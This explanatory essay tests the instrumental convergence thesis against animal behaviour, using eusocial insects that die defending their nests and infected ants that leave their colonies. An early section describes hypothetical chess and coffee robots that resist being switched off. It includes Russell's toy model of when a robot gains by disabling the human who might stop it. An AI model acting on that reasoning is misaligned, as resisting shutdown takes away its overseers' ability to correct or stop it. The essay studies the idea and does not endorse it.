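# What animals show about whether all agents share the same drives

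## The claim that all agents share certain drives, and how animals can test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company, a chess program or, arguably, a bee. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone whose final goal is to see Venice, getting a train ticket is an instrumental goal. Some instrumental goals, such as staying alive, learning about the world and gathering resources, help with a great many final goals, so according to the thesis almost any capable agent will end up pursuing them.

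Philosophers and computer scientists developed the thesis to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody had built yet. But it is a claim about agents in general, so it should also apply to animals, of which biologists have described more than a million species. Some animals die defending a nest, avoid anything unfamiliar, or stop gathering food once they have enough, which seems to count against the thesis. How much it does depends on exactly what the thesis claims and on where an animal's goals come from.

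### Chess robots and coffee robots

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro first stated the argument in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" to share a set of drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He thought such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

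Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture about the paper, described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and the robot will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot will also try to get more of them, though nobody programmed either aim into it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the reasoning to exploration, because an agent that benefits from resources also benefits from searching for them, and from searching before its rivals do.

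The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining any of several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these things "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He named five of them and attached conditions to each.

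| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | Where Bostrom expects it to weaken or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | The goal does not reach into the future, or the agent can make exact copies of itself |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will go on working for them | A change of goals wins trust or pleases others, the agent wants to have other goals, or storing the goal costs too much |
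| Cognitive enhancement (better reasoning, more information) | Better decisions reach the goal more often | Knowledge is costly, irrelevant to the goal, or available from a reliable expert |
| Technological perfection (more output from the same inputs) | Efficient methods leave more for the goal | Getting, learning and fitting in the new method costs more than it gains |
| Resource acquisition | Space, time, matter and energy serve almost any project | The agent has no cheap way to gather or use more, or rivals already hold what there is |

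The right-hand column matters for animals. Bostrom predicts limitless resource gathering for one kind of agent, a superintelligence that has no rivals and can expand very easily, though readers often remember this as the whole thesis. Even if such an agent wanted only 32 paperclips, it could keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32. But Bostrom also wrote that agents without the technology to gather and convert resources easily may often find further gathering not worth the effort. No animal other than humans has that technology, so a lion that sleeps beside half a carcass doesn't contradict Bostrom's version of the thesis.

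In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected value of an agent's best decision. Information that could not change the decision has a value of zero. The value is never negative if getting the information has no drawbacks, but a real animal uses time and energy to look around and may attract a predator. Bostrom gives the sea squirt larva as an example of an agent that is better off with less intelligence. It swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

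Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the argument in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do that if it is dead, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Russell stressed that this wish to go on existing follows from having a purpose, rather than being added by a designer or being innate, as people assume it is in living things.

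Russell later put the point as a toy mathematical model in a public argument with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions that move it from one state to another, and some states give a reward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and a human will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot ignores the human, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables the human, without losing any reward, its expected reward rises to 1, so the best plan includes pressing the button however small *p* is. If pressing the button instead reduces the reward by *c*, for example because other humans retaliate, the robot should press it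 only if *p* is greater than *c*.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side, objected in effect that *c* is large, because killing humans is risky and there are usually better plans. LeCun objected that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has handed over the coffee. These objections show how much the behaviour depends on the goal and on numbers such as *c*, but neither counts against Russell's claim that a machine can come to protect itself without any emotion or survival instinct. Other formal treatments of the general argument include *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) and *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow).

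### Three readings of the claim

People who argue about whether all agents share the same drives often have different claims in mind, and an animal that is a counterexample to one claim may be irrelevant to another.

The universal reading is that every agent has the drive. Some of Omohundro's phrases suggest this, such as the "universal" in his 2013 title. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applied the drives to "any system which is trying to accomplish something" and included biological minds, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A single real agent without the drive would refute this reading, which no number of examples could prove. Omohundro qualified the claim by setting aside "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. His definition of a drive also allows that something may counteract the tendency. That exception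 is reasonable but easy to abuse. If a defender of the claim explains every self-sacrificing animal as a case of a "counteracted" drive, nothing an animal does could count against it. To keep the claim testable, the defender has to identify what counteracts the drive, using evidence other than the drive's absence.

On the majority reading, most agents have the drive, which is closest to Bostrom's "many intelligent agents". This claim allows exceptions, so a single suicidal insect doesn't refute it, and only a survey could. The result would depend mainly on nematode worms, the most numerous animals on Earth, if the survey counted individuals, and mainly on insects if it counted species. Whatever the unit, living animals are a skewed sample of possible agents. Every one of them descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so it would not be surprising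 to find that most animals avoid death.

On the conditional reading, an agent has a given drive when that drive serves its goals. Omohundro summed up his argument this way in 2016. Each sentence of his summary begins "If your goal is to play good chess", adds that something helps or hinders chess, and concludes that the agent should seek or resist it. An agent would count against this reading if it lacked a drive whose benefits to its goals would outweigh its drawbacks, or if it kept a drive that had stopped being useful. The best support would come from drives that appear and disappear as conditions change, ideally within one species or one individual.

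Several cases offered as objections to instrumental convergence are what the conditional reading predicts. One is LeCun's robot, which has no reason to resist being switched off once the coffee has arrived. Another is Russell's proposed solution to the off-switch problem, a machine that aims to satisfy human values but is unsure what they are. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a human who reaches for the switch is probably about to prevent a mistake. Omohundro considered a system whose goal is that good chess be played, no matter who plays it. It will normally preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment than of any other system's. But *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (Omohundro, 2012) adds that it would willingly sacrifice itself if it became convinced that another system was equally committed and could make better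 use of its resources. A biologist would describe a worker bee's sacrifice for its nestmates in similar terms.

The conditional reading can also be circular. Someone who infers an animal's goals from its behaviour will always find that the behaviour serves those goals. If a bee dies defending its colony, for example, they can conclude that its goal was the colony's safety, which self-preservation would not have served, and so keep the thesis. This kind of argument could accommodate any behaviour. Evolutionary theory offers a way to avoid the circularity, by predicting from facts other than the behaviour when an animal should protect itself and when it should not.

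### When selection favours dying

Biologists explain an animal's behaviour in two ways. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that moves the animal now, such as a hormone, a reflex or a learned association. An ultimate explanation gives the reason natural selection favoured that mechanism. For example, a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. The proximate explanation is that a gaping mouth and a loud begging call trigger feeding. The ultimate explanation is that warblers which fed the gaping mouths in their nests raised more young than those which did not, because the mouths usually belonged to their own chicks. The warbler has something like the goal of filling mouths, not the goal of spreading its genes, which would lead it to throw the cuckoo out.

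Natural selection favours a gene when the gene's effects leave more copies of it in later generations. Some of those copies pass through the animal's own offspring. Others pass through its relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene because they got it from the same ancestors. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on gene copies by both routes, with the effect through relatives weighted by how closely related they are. In 1964 the English biologist W. D. Hamilton drew from this a condition that biologists now know as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping a relative when

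*r* × *B* > *C*

where *r* is the relatedness between the two animals, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper, both in numbers of offspring.

In a species where both sexes carry two sets of chromosomes, as humans do, each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random. A copy that one sibling received therefore has an even chance of having reached a full sibling too, so *r* between full siblings is 0.5. Suppose that an animal which would otherwise have had 2 more offspring dies while driving a predator away from its full siblings, and that the siblings it saves have 5 offspring they would not otherwise have had. Then *r* × *B* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so selection favours the behaviour. If the rescue had led to only 3 extra offspring, *r* × *B* would have been 1.5 and selection would have worked against it. First cousins have a relatedness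 of one eighth, so the same death would have to lead to more than 16 extra offspring among them for selection to favour it.

The arithmetic describes which mechanisms spread when their effects are averaged over many animals and occasions. The animal doesn't have to calculate anything, and the mechanism may be as crude as a tendency to attack anything large that comes near the nest.

Hamilton's rule gives the conditional reading the independent measure it needs, because a researcher can get *r* from a family tree or DNA, and in principle *B* and *C* by counting offspring, before knowing whether the animal will sacrifice itself. The rule also implies that how much an animal loses by dying changes over its lifetime. For an animal that has bred for the last time and has no young left to care for, *C* is close to zero, and selection does little to keep it alive. The coffee robot is in roughly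 the same position after delivery. In practice, *B* and *C* are hard to measure in the wild, and a biologist who estimates them only after watching the sacrifice may be able to adjust them to fit. Predictions made in advance, and experiments that change *B* or *C*, therefore deserve more weight than explanations after the fact.

### Counting origins

A drive may turn up in thousands of species for two reasons. One ancestor may have had it and passed it to all its descendants, which biologists call homology, or several lineages may have evolved it separately, which they call convergent evolution.

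In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) illustrated convergent evolution with sharks and dolphins. Both have smooth, tapered bodies with fins and a powerful tail, yet their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Sharks are fish, while dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land. Dolphins still breathe air, and they beat their tails up and down rather than side to side as sharks do. Both had to move fast through water without wasting energy, and few body shapes do that well. Kulveit and Hadshar imagined alien scientists who know nothing of Earth's physics and have only digital models of animals and some of their evolutionary history. They thought the aliens could probably work out a fair amount about water from cases like this, and hoped researchers could learn about the pressures on intelligent systems in the same indirect way.

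To find out how often a trait evolved, biologists first draw a family tree of the species, mostly from DNA. They note which species have the trait, then look for the plausible history that explains the pattern with the fewest gains and losses. If every species with the trait sits on one branch, it probably arose once. If those species are scattered across the tree, and each has close relatives without the trait, it probably arose several times. Differences in how the trait is built, such as the direction of the tail beat, help confirm separate origins.

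Only separate origins of a trait are good evidence of a general pressure to evolve it. Roughly 10,000 species of birds have feathers, but they all inherited them from the same ancestors, so they count as one event when we ask whether animals in general tend to evolve feathers. Kulveit and Hadshar similarly argued that the number of animals with hooves shows that hooves do no great harm, but not that they are an especially good solution. However, if a trait has lasted for hundreds of millions of years in very different surroundings, selection may well have kept it in place, since lineages do lose traits that are no longer useful. A trait can also persist because the body has no easy way to get rid of it, and persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

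Convergence also has limits. Sharks and dolphins are both vertebrates, and Kulveit and Hadshar noted that invertebrates under the same conditions do not arrive at that body shape. They pictured this as a basin in which lineages already inside slide towards the same low point, while those outside go elsewhere. Convergence on a drive among any number of animals does not show how far the basin extends, and in particular whether it includes agents that are not animals.

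Nearly all animals avoid injury, but this is weak evidence that all agents share a drive for self-preservation, because animals may have inherited part of this behavior from very old common ancestors, and the sample could hardly have turned out otherwise. The exceptions are more informative. Termites are grouped with cockroaches, and ants and bees with wasps, so if workers in both groups die for their colonies, the two lines probably evolved this behavior separately. If self-sacrifice evolved independently several times under similar conditions, that would suggest those conditions favor it, just as the tapered bodies of sharks and dolphins suggest a pressure towards that shape. This would refute the universal reading, that all agents share the drive, and support the conditional one, that the drive depends on an agent's conditions.

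### Drives that selection built in and goals that an agent works out

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for what Omohundro had described, because it suggests an urge that a person feels and may or may not resist through willpower. Nobody has that sort of drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing taxes is useful for almost anything a person might want. People file because they have worked out what happens if they do not. In the animal cases, "drive" has to mean any lasting tendency to seek or avoid something, whether the tendency evolved or the agent arrived at it by reasoning.

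An innate drive and a reasoned plan can produce the same behaviour. A young squirrel that has never seen a winter will bury nuts, and a householder who has read the storm forecast will fill the cellar with tins. Both are storing food against a shortage, but they behave differently once storing stops being useful. The householder stops buying tins on hearing that the storm has turned out to sea, while the squirrel goes on burying nuts even in a heated room where someone fills its bowl every day.

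Experimenters use the same idea on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for a particular food and then, away from the lever, make the food repulsive by pairing it with illness. When the rat returns to the lever and pressing no longer delivers food, it should press less if it had been pressing to get the food, but carry on if it had been pressing out of habit. Tests like this can show that an animal treats a simple action as a means to an end. It is far harder to show that an animal treats its own survival that way, because the animal would need some grasp of what its death would prevent. Most of the evidence from animals therefore concerns drives that natural selection built in.

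The instrumental convergence thesis is mainly about goals that agents adopt through reasoning. Bostrom expected agents to pursue convergent goals because they recognise reasons to, and he thought the prediction was more useful for more intelligent agents. Omohundro distinguished less sharply between reasoned and built-in behaviour. He pointed out in 2012 that simple insects avoid predators expertly although their actions are entirely pre-programmed, and he treated evolution as a process that shapes such creatures to survive and replicate. On this view, selection over many generations has fitted the insect's behaviour to these ends, so the insect doesn't have to reason about how to achieve them.

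There is a lot to be said for this comparison, but it is loose in three places. First, in all animals, from warblers to termites, natural selection retained whatever traits left more gene copies. A drive that they share therefore shows what one standard of success produces in many different circumstances, whereas the thesis is about agents with many different final goals. Animals do differ in their proximate goals. For example, one feeds its young and another repairs a web. But they resemble the agents Bostrom had in mind only at that level.

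An animal may also lack a useful drive simply because lacking it never put its ancestors at a disadvantage. Omohundro observed in his lecture that evolution puts pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a machine that could redesign itself might look for every weakness it could have.

Natural selection can turn a means into an end. It favors survival as a means to reproduction, but an animal may fear death for its own sake. Bostrom thought that survival is usually one of a human's final goals, and he expected even an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and predators, because it would be a product of evolution. He thought an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. *The Selfish Machine* describes some optimists who go further and argue that AI will lack a hunger for dominance because it did not evolve. A gazelle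 that runs from a lion is therefore weak evidence that agents in general discover self-preservation as a means to their goals.

In his argument with Russell, LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. Orangutans are clever, so if dominance were useful for almost any goal, they should have worked that out. But dominance is useful only to an animal that regularly meets others of its kind and can take something from them, and an ape that mostly forages alone may gain very little by it. To use orangutans as evidence against instrumental convergence, one would first have to show that dominating other orangutans would have got them more of what they want.

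## Bee, ant and termite workers that die defending the nest

Insect nests are the obvious place to look for a counterexample to the universal reading, on which every agent protects itself, because workers in several species defend the nest in ways that kill them. Some bees, including honeybees, and all ants and termites are eusocial, which means they live in colonies where some members reproduce little or not at all and help others to reproduce. Biologists call most of these helpers workers. The nest they defend contains the colony's breeders, young and food.

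In some of these species, the worker's anatomy makes her almost certain to die once she attacks, while in others she could save herself at any moment by letting go but holds on anyway.

### How a honeybee loses her sting

A honeybee's sting is about 2.5 millimetres long and evolved from an egg-laying tube, so only females have one. It has a hollow shaft and two barbed blades, called lancets, which slide along rails on the shaft. In *Structures, properties, and functions of the stings of honey bees*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2015) filmed bees stinging a block of silicone and measured the forces on stings that they pushed into other materials.

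The bee first pushes the tip of its sting through the surface. The two lancets then move forward in turn, each cutting a little deeper while its barbs keep it from slipping back. Venom flows into the wound through a canal between the shaft and the lancets. The whole thrust takes about a second and a half.

Zhao and colleagues found that pulling a bee's sting out of pigskin took on average 3.3 times as much force as pushing it in, although the ratio varied a good deal between stings. In silica gel, which has no fibres, pulling it out took only about 0.6 times as much force as pushing it in. The difference suggests that fibres in the skin catch on the barbs. A bee that tries to pull free of a mammal's skin may therefore tear the sting and some of her internal organs out of her abdomen, and she then dies within hours or days.

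After the bee has gone, the sting she leaves behind keeps working its way in and injecting venom, because it includes the muscles that drive the lancets and pump the venom, the nerves that coordinate them, and the glands that make and store the venom. Microscopy Australia (2025) adds that it contains the source of an alarm scent that alerts other workers. In *Removing bee stings*, Visscher, Vetter and Camazine (1996) found that stings caused more swelling the longer they stayed in, and that even a few seconds made a difference. An animal that swats the bee straight away still gets most of the dose unless it also removes the sting.

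A paper wasp can sting repeatedly without dying. Its sting has barbs, like a honeybee's, but they lie tucked in behind the shaft, so the sting slides out easily. Zhao and colleagues point out that paper wasps are predators and use their stings more often, whereas honeybees feed on nectar and pollen and sting when threatened. A paper wasp that lost its sting could no longer hunt for food.

The honeybee is the most familiar example of self-sacrifice in insects, but a slightly awkward one for the question of drives, because a worker that stings need not be trying to die, or even be indifferent to dying. She attacks, as many animals do to defend their young, and dies because her sting is barbed.

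### Ants and termites that burst

Some ants and termites defend the colony by rupturing their own bodies to release a harmful fluid, a behaviour biologists call autothysis. The best-known examples in the forests of Southeast Asia are ants of the genus *Colobopsis*. Laciny, Zettel and colleagues (2018) described one species from Brunei in *Colobopsis explodens sp. n., model species for studies on "exploding ants"*. Its colonies contain thousands of ants and spread through the treetops, and the one they studied covered at least 2,500 square metres.

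The small workers, which make up most of the colony, do the bursting. Each has a pair of greatly enlarged jaw glands that extend back into the gaster, the bulbous rear part of an ant's body. A threatened worker often raises her gaster first. If the fight goes on, she contracts it until the body wall splits, which kills her and releases a sticky, bright yellow fluid that smells of spice onto her opponent. The fluid irritates rival insects and can kill them. The colony also has larger workers with plug-shaped heads, but they hardly ever leave the nest.

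The termite *Neocapritermes taracua*, from South America, has a more elaborate weapon with two components, which it keeps apart until the moment it bursts. Bourguignon, Šobotník and colleagues, in *Molecular Mechanism of the Two-Component Suicidal Weapon of Neocapritermes taracua Old Workers*, worked out the chemistry in colonies from French Guiana:

1. Glands on the worker's back secrete a protein called BP76 into two outside pouches, where it forms blue crystals.
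2. The salivary glands, inside the body, fill with hydroquinones, which are only mildly toxic.
3. When an enemy attacks, the termite bites. If the danger becomes acute, its body splits and the contents of the salivary glands spill over the crystals.
4. BP76 is a laccase, a type of enzyme that uses oxygen to alter other molecules. It rapidly converts the hydroquinones into benzoquinones, which are highly toxic.
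5. The crystals turn very sticky on contact with the termite's blood. The termite survives for a few minutes, long enough to smear the mixture on any opponent it can reach.

Šobotník, Kutalová and colleagues (2014) found that the worker's body always splits along a line of weakness joining the front ends of the two pouches, where a split will mix the two components.

The team that discovered the weapon had tested it on another termite species. According to National Geographic's *Aging termites put on suicide backpacks full of chemical weapons*, a dab of the fluid paralysed 28 per cent of those termites and killed 65 per cent. Removing the crystals made the fluid far less deadly. Adding crystals to the fluid of young workers, which normally have few or none, made it toxic, though still less toxic than the fluid of old workers.

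Šobotník, Bourguignon and colleagues (2012) reported that as termite workers age, they carry more defensive chemicals and become readier to explode, while their ability to collect food declines. Termites' jaws wear down with use, and the workers with the bluntest jaws had the largest stores of crystals. Old "blue" workers were more aggressive than young "white" ones and "burst sooner after being seized by their opponents", the researchers wrote in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Termites*. Young workers can burst too, but Robert Hanus, one of the team, told the journalist Susan Milius that they need much more provocation.

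Later chemical analysis showed that both components of the weapon, the crystals and the salivary hydroquinones, build up with age. Bourguignon and colleagues found hydroquinones in the salivary glands of the older blue workers but detected none in those of the younger white workers, whose bursting fluid contained only traces of benzoquinones. This probably explains why adding crystals to a young worker's fluid did not make it as deadly as an old worker's.

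The glands that make the crystals are most active in the middle of a termite worker's life and much less active in very old workers, so the termite builds most of its weapon well before it is likely to use it. This makes it unlikely that old termites burst simply because they are falling apart. Škerlová, Brynda and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal structure of blue laccase BP76*, found that the weapon's enzyme is unusually stable and stays active as a solid for as long as the worker lives.

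Bursting to defend the nest has evolved many times. Bourguignon and colleagues list six groups of termites in which it arose independently, in the soldiers of four and the workers of two. *Colobopsis* ants, which are only distantly related to termites, are a seventh case. The mechanisms differ, as expected if the origins were separate. *Colobopsis* ants use jaw glands, and some termite soldiers use a gland in the head. In *Anenteotermes cherubimi sp. n., a tiny dehiscent termite from Central Africa*, Scheffrahn and Roisin (2018) recount earlier observations of two African termites that have no soldiers, whose workers seize an ant in their jaws and convulse until the abdomen splits and the gut comes out. So many separate origins suggest a general evolutionary pressure towards dying for the nest when it houses a colony of relatives.

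### Bees that do not let go, and ants that lock themselves out

Stingless bees are relatives of the honeybee that live throughout the tropics and defend themselves mainly by biting. Biting does not itself harm the bee, so a stingless bee that dies in an attack could have stopped. In *Appetite for self-destruction*, Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues (2014) measured how many bees would let themselves be torn apart rather than let go.

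Researchers tested 59 colonies of 12 bee species in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. They provoked each colony by waving a small black felt flag within 5 centimetres of the nest entrance for up to a minute, and recorded whether the bees attacked, how quickly, in what numbers and for how long. In 302 of these tests, 868 bees bit the flag. *Trigona* bees were the fiercest. They attacked within about eight seconds and held on for several minutes on average, and one kept biting for almost 52 minutes.

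The researchers ran a second test on the six species that had attacked more than half the time and had bitten for more than 15 seconds on average, using 30 bees of each. They carried the flag 20 metres from the nest with the bees still attached, and brushed each bee for five seconds with a small paintbrush, which did no damage. If she held on, they gripped her wings with forceps and pulled until she let go or came apart. Usually a wing tore, and sometimes the body broke in two and left the head clamped to the felt. The researchers counted a bee as self-sacrificing if she could no longer fly, because she could not have got home.

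| Species | Typical colony size | Response to the flag | Biting bees fatally injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigona hyalinata* | Large | Always attacked | 83% |
| *Trigona fuscipennis*, *Trigona spinipes* | Large | Always attacked | From 33% to about 40% |
| *Partamona helleri* | Small | Always attacked | Between 7% and 23% |
| *Scaptotrigona depilis*, *Tetragona clavipes* | Medium | Usually attacked | Between 7% and 23% |
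| *Tetragonisca angustula*, *Frieseomelitta varia*, *Melipona scutellaris* | Small or very small | Sometimes attacked | No test |
| *Melipona quadrifasciata*, *Melipona rufiventris*, *Leurotrigona muelleri* | Very small | Never attacked | No test |

The 83 per cent covers only bees that had already chosen to attack, so it doesn't mean that five in six *Trigona hyalinata* workers would die for the nest. The felt flag also never flinched or retreated, whereas a real animal might have fled long before the bee had to choose between keeping her grip and saving her wings. Still, the bees could have escaped, and many didn't try to dodge the brush or the forceps. This is better evidence than the honeybee's sting that a worker can lack the tendency to save herself when her life is in danger, because here her survival depends entirely on what she does.

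Shackleton and colleagues also describe an ant whose workers die protecting the nest when no enemy is present. In 2008 Adam Tofilski and colleagues reported that workers of *Forelius pusillus* close the nest entrances from the outside each evening. The ants that finish the job are shut out overnight, and most die before the others reopen the nest in the morning. A sealed entrance is presumably harder for a predator to find, but ants die this way every night, whether or not a predator comes. The colony loses very little if the workers that stay out are old and would have died within days anyway.

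### What a sterile worker has to lose

Hamilton's rule weighs a helper's lost offspring against the benefit to her relatives, but a sterile worker has no offspring to lose. What her death uses up is the work she would otherwise have done for the colony. That work would have benefited the same relatives as her sacrifice does, so relatedness appears on both sides and cancels out. We can then count everything in swarms. A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, when a queen leaves with part of the workforce to found a new colony. The worker's death pays when

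*s* × *F* > *W*

where *s* is the rise in the colony's chance of survival that her death brings about, *F* is the number of swarms the colony can expect to produce in future if it survives, and *W* is the number of swarms that her remaining work would have added.

In a made-up example, a colony can expect to produce two more swarms if it survives an attack, and one worker's fatal sting raises its chance of surviving by 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The sting therefore gains the colony 0.00005 × 2 = 0.0001 swarms on average. An old worker with only a few days of foraging left might add 0.00005 swarms if she lived, so she should sting, because the colony gains twice what it loses. A young worker who would add 0.0005 swarms should not, because the colony would lose five times what it gained.

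But the young worker should die too if the attack is so serious that her sting would raise the colony's chance of survival by more than 0.00025. By this calculation, young workers should hold back for longer and sacrifice themselves only under greater threat. *Neocapritermes taracua* fits this closely. In these termites *s* also rises with age, because an old worker's fluid is much deadlier, so both sides of the inequality increasingly favour bursting as the worker ages. Shackleton and colleagues note that in many social insects, including stingless bees, older workers take on dangerous jobs such as guarding. The bees that flew out at the flag were probably among the oldest in their nests.

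Colony size should matter too. If 10,000 workers produce the two swarms, the average worker's share is 0.0002 of a swarm. With only 100 workers, her share is 0.02, so her death would have to do a hundred times as much good to be worth it. Shackleton and colleagues similarly note that an attack that kills 20 bees removes 0.2 per cent of the workers in a colony of 10,000 and 20 per cent of those in a colony of 100. In their study, the three *Trigona* species had the largest colonies and the most suicidal workers, and the species that never attacked all had very small colonies.

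The match is suggestive, but it rests on few cases. The three *Trigona* species belong to one genus and may have inherited their ferocity from a single ancestor. *Partamona helleri* attacked every time although its colonies are small. In theory, small colonies might sometimes fight hard because each defender may make more difference to the outcome when there are few of them. Shackleton and colleagues did not attempt a formal test with so few species.

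Nobody has measured *s*, *F* and *W* for a real colony under attack, so the calculation is useful mainly for predicting which workers should be more ready to die than others. It would count against the calculation if young termites burst more readily than old ones with worn jaws and a full load of toxin.

### Termites that can still breed

If workers die for the colony because they have little reproduction of their own to lose, then helpers that can still become parents should sacrifice much less for it. The Australian drywood termite *Cryptotermes secundus* has such helpers. Each colony lives inside a single piece of dead wood, which it also eats. Apart from eggs and small larvae, about 95 per cent of its members are large immature termites, which biologists used to call workers. Any of them may grow wings and leave to found a colony, or stay and take over breeding if the king or queen dies.

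Korb (2007), in *Workers of a drywood termite do not work*, tested whether the workers stay in their home colony to help raise their younger siblings. If so, more of them should stay when there are more young to raise. Korb took 24 colonies from a mangrove swamp near Darwin and divided them into eight sets of three, matched for size. In each set, Korb left one colony unchanged, added about 20 per cent more eggs and young larvae to the second, and added termites of all ages to the third to check whether extra individuals alone had an effect.

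By the next swarming season, an average of 15.5 termites had left or were about to leave each unaltered colony, compared with 9.6 for colonies with extra young and 14.2 for those with extra termites of all ages. The helping hypothesis predicts fewer departures from colonies with extra young, as observed, but the numbers varied so much between colonies that the difference was not statistically significant. The treatment accounted for 4 per cent of the variation and colony size for 62 per cent. With eight colonies in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

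Korb's observations of behaviour are more convincing. In more than 300 hours of observing more than 600 termites from over 40 colonies, no large immature fed or groomed a dependent larva. The large immatures did feed and groom one another, but a closer study of ten individuals found that each received about as much as it gave. They also provided no specialised defence, which came from the colony's sterile soldiers, usually only two in number.

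So within one family, only the members that cannot breed take the risks, as we would expect if the prospect of reproducing makes an animal's life worth guarding. But unlike *Neocapritermes*, *Cryptotermes* lives inside its food, so it has no dangerous foraging to do and its young can feed themselves from an early age, which leaves less need for help. The comparison therefore can't show whether *Cryptotermes* termites take fewer risks because they might still breed or because their colonies need less help.

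### Workers that avoid danger

None of these insects is generally reckless. Termites defend themselves mostly by staying behind walls of earth or wood, and *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* describes direct confrontation as a last resort. A *Neocapritermes* worker bites before it bursts, and if biting is enough, it survives without mixing its two chemicals. In the three stingless bee species that never attacked, the guards stayed inside the entrance and often retreated further when the flag came near. Their nests tend to have very narrow entrances, where an intruder has to face the guards one at a time, so retreating may be a good defence. Even among *Trigona hyalinata*, about one biting bee in six let go before the forceps did fatal damage.

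Unless the colony is the real agent and the worker only a part of it, these workers show that the claim that every agent guards its own life is false. They avoid danger in some circumstances and accept certain death in others. A biologist can identify what might counteract a drive to survive (sterility, a nest full of relatives, few working days left) without first seeing the worker die. But explaining the deaths this way makes the drive depend on circumstances, which means accepting the conditional reading instead of the universal one. *Neocapritermes taracua* is common in many Amazonian forests, so these termites can't be set aside as a rarity like Omohundro's "perverse" goals.

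## Infected ants that leave the nest or signal to be killed

Workers die defending the nest far more often than queens do, but queens stay inside and seldom meet the enemy. A honeybee queen's sting also has smaller barbs than a worker's, so in principle she can use it repeatedly. Infection allows a better comparison because an experimenter can give queens and workers of one species the same fungus and see what each does before it dies. In most ants, a fertilised egg can become a queen or a worker, depending largely on how the colony feeds and rears it, so the castes differ much more in their roles than in their genes. A dying ant also has no intruder to fight, so its leaving the nest can't be a side effect of an attack, as a honeybee's death may be.

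Most of these experiments use *Metarhizium*, a soil fungus that infects many kinds of insect. Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) describe its life cycle in *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*. Spores stick to an insect and grow through its outer casing within a day or two. The insect is not contagious while the fungus spreads inside it. One to three days after the insect dies, the fungus grows out of the corpse and releases millions of new spores. An infected ant is therefore a danger to her nestmates mainly if she dies near them.

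### Workers that leave before they die

In 2010 Jürgen Heinze and Bartosz Walter, of the University of Regensburg, reported an experiment on *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, a tiny ant that lives in small colonies. According to National Geographic's *Terminally ill ants choose to die alone*, they exposed 70 workers to *Metarhizium* spores, and three-quarters died within ten days. At least 70 per cent of the ants that died had left the nest hours or days earlier and died away from the others. The researchers found another 21 per cent dead outside but couldn't tell whether they had left by themselves. Ants that had left did not look for food or approach their nestmates, and they tried to leave again if someone put them back in the nest.

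Leaving the nest shortened the ants' lives. Heinze and Walter poisoned some workers with carbon dioxide, which makes them die early, and then blocked the exits of some nests. The poisoned ants that were kept inside lived longer than those that could leave. *Social Evolution*, a commentary by Chapuisat published with the study, took this as evidence of a real sacrifice and contrasted it with a similar habit in bumblebees. Bumblebee workers with fly larvae growing inside them spend the night outside the nest, where the cold slows the larvae down and the bees live longer.

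The ant gives up little by leaving, though. In the nest-defence calculation above, *W* was the amount a worker's remaining work would add to the colony's reproduction. For a worker with a few hours or days to live, *W* is close to zero, so the benefit of leaving outweighs the loss even if there is only a slight chance that her corpse would infect her relatives. Healthy workers in the same nests made short foraging trips and came back. An individual ant thus seems to lose the drive to stay where it is safe once she can add little to the colony's reproduction, as the conditional reading predicts.

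However, nobody had shown that leaving reduces disease. Chapuisat pointed out that testing this would require comparing a colony's losses when infected ants die inside the nest with its losses when they die outside. Dying ants might also leave for another reason, such as saving scarce food.

### Queens that stay

In *Queens stay, workers leave*, Giehr and Heinze (2018) compared queens and workers in a related species, *Temnothorax crassispinus*, which lives in hollow acorns and twigs with one queen per colony. They split 19 colonies into a part with the queen and a part without her, and gave each part 18 young and 18 old workers. They then treated the queens and young workers with a liquid that either contained spores or did not. No colony had both an infected queen and deliberately infected workers.

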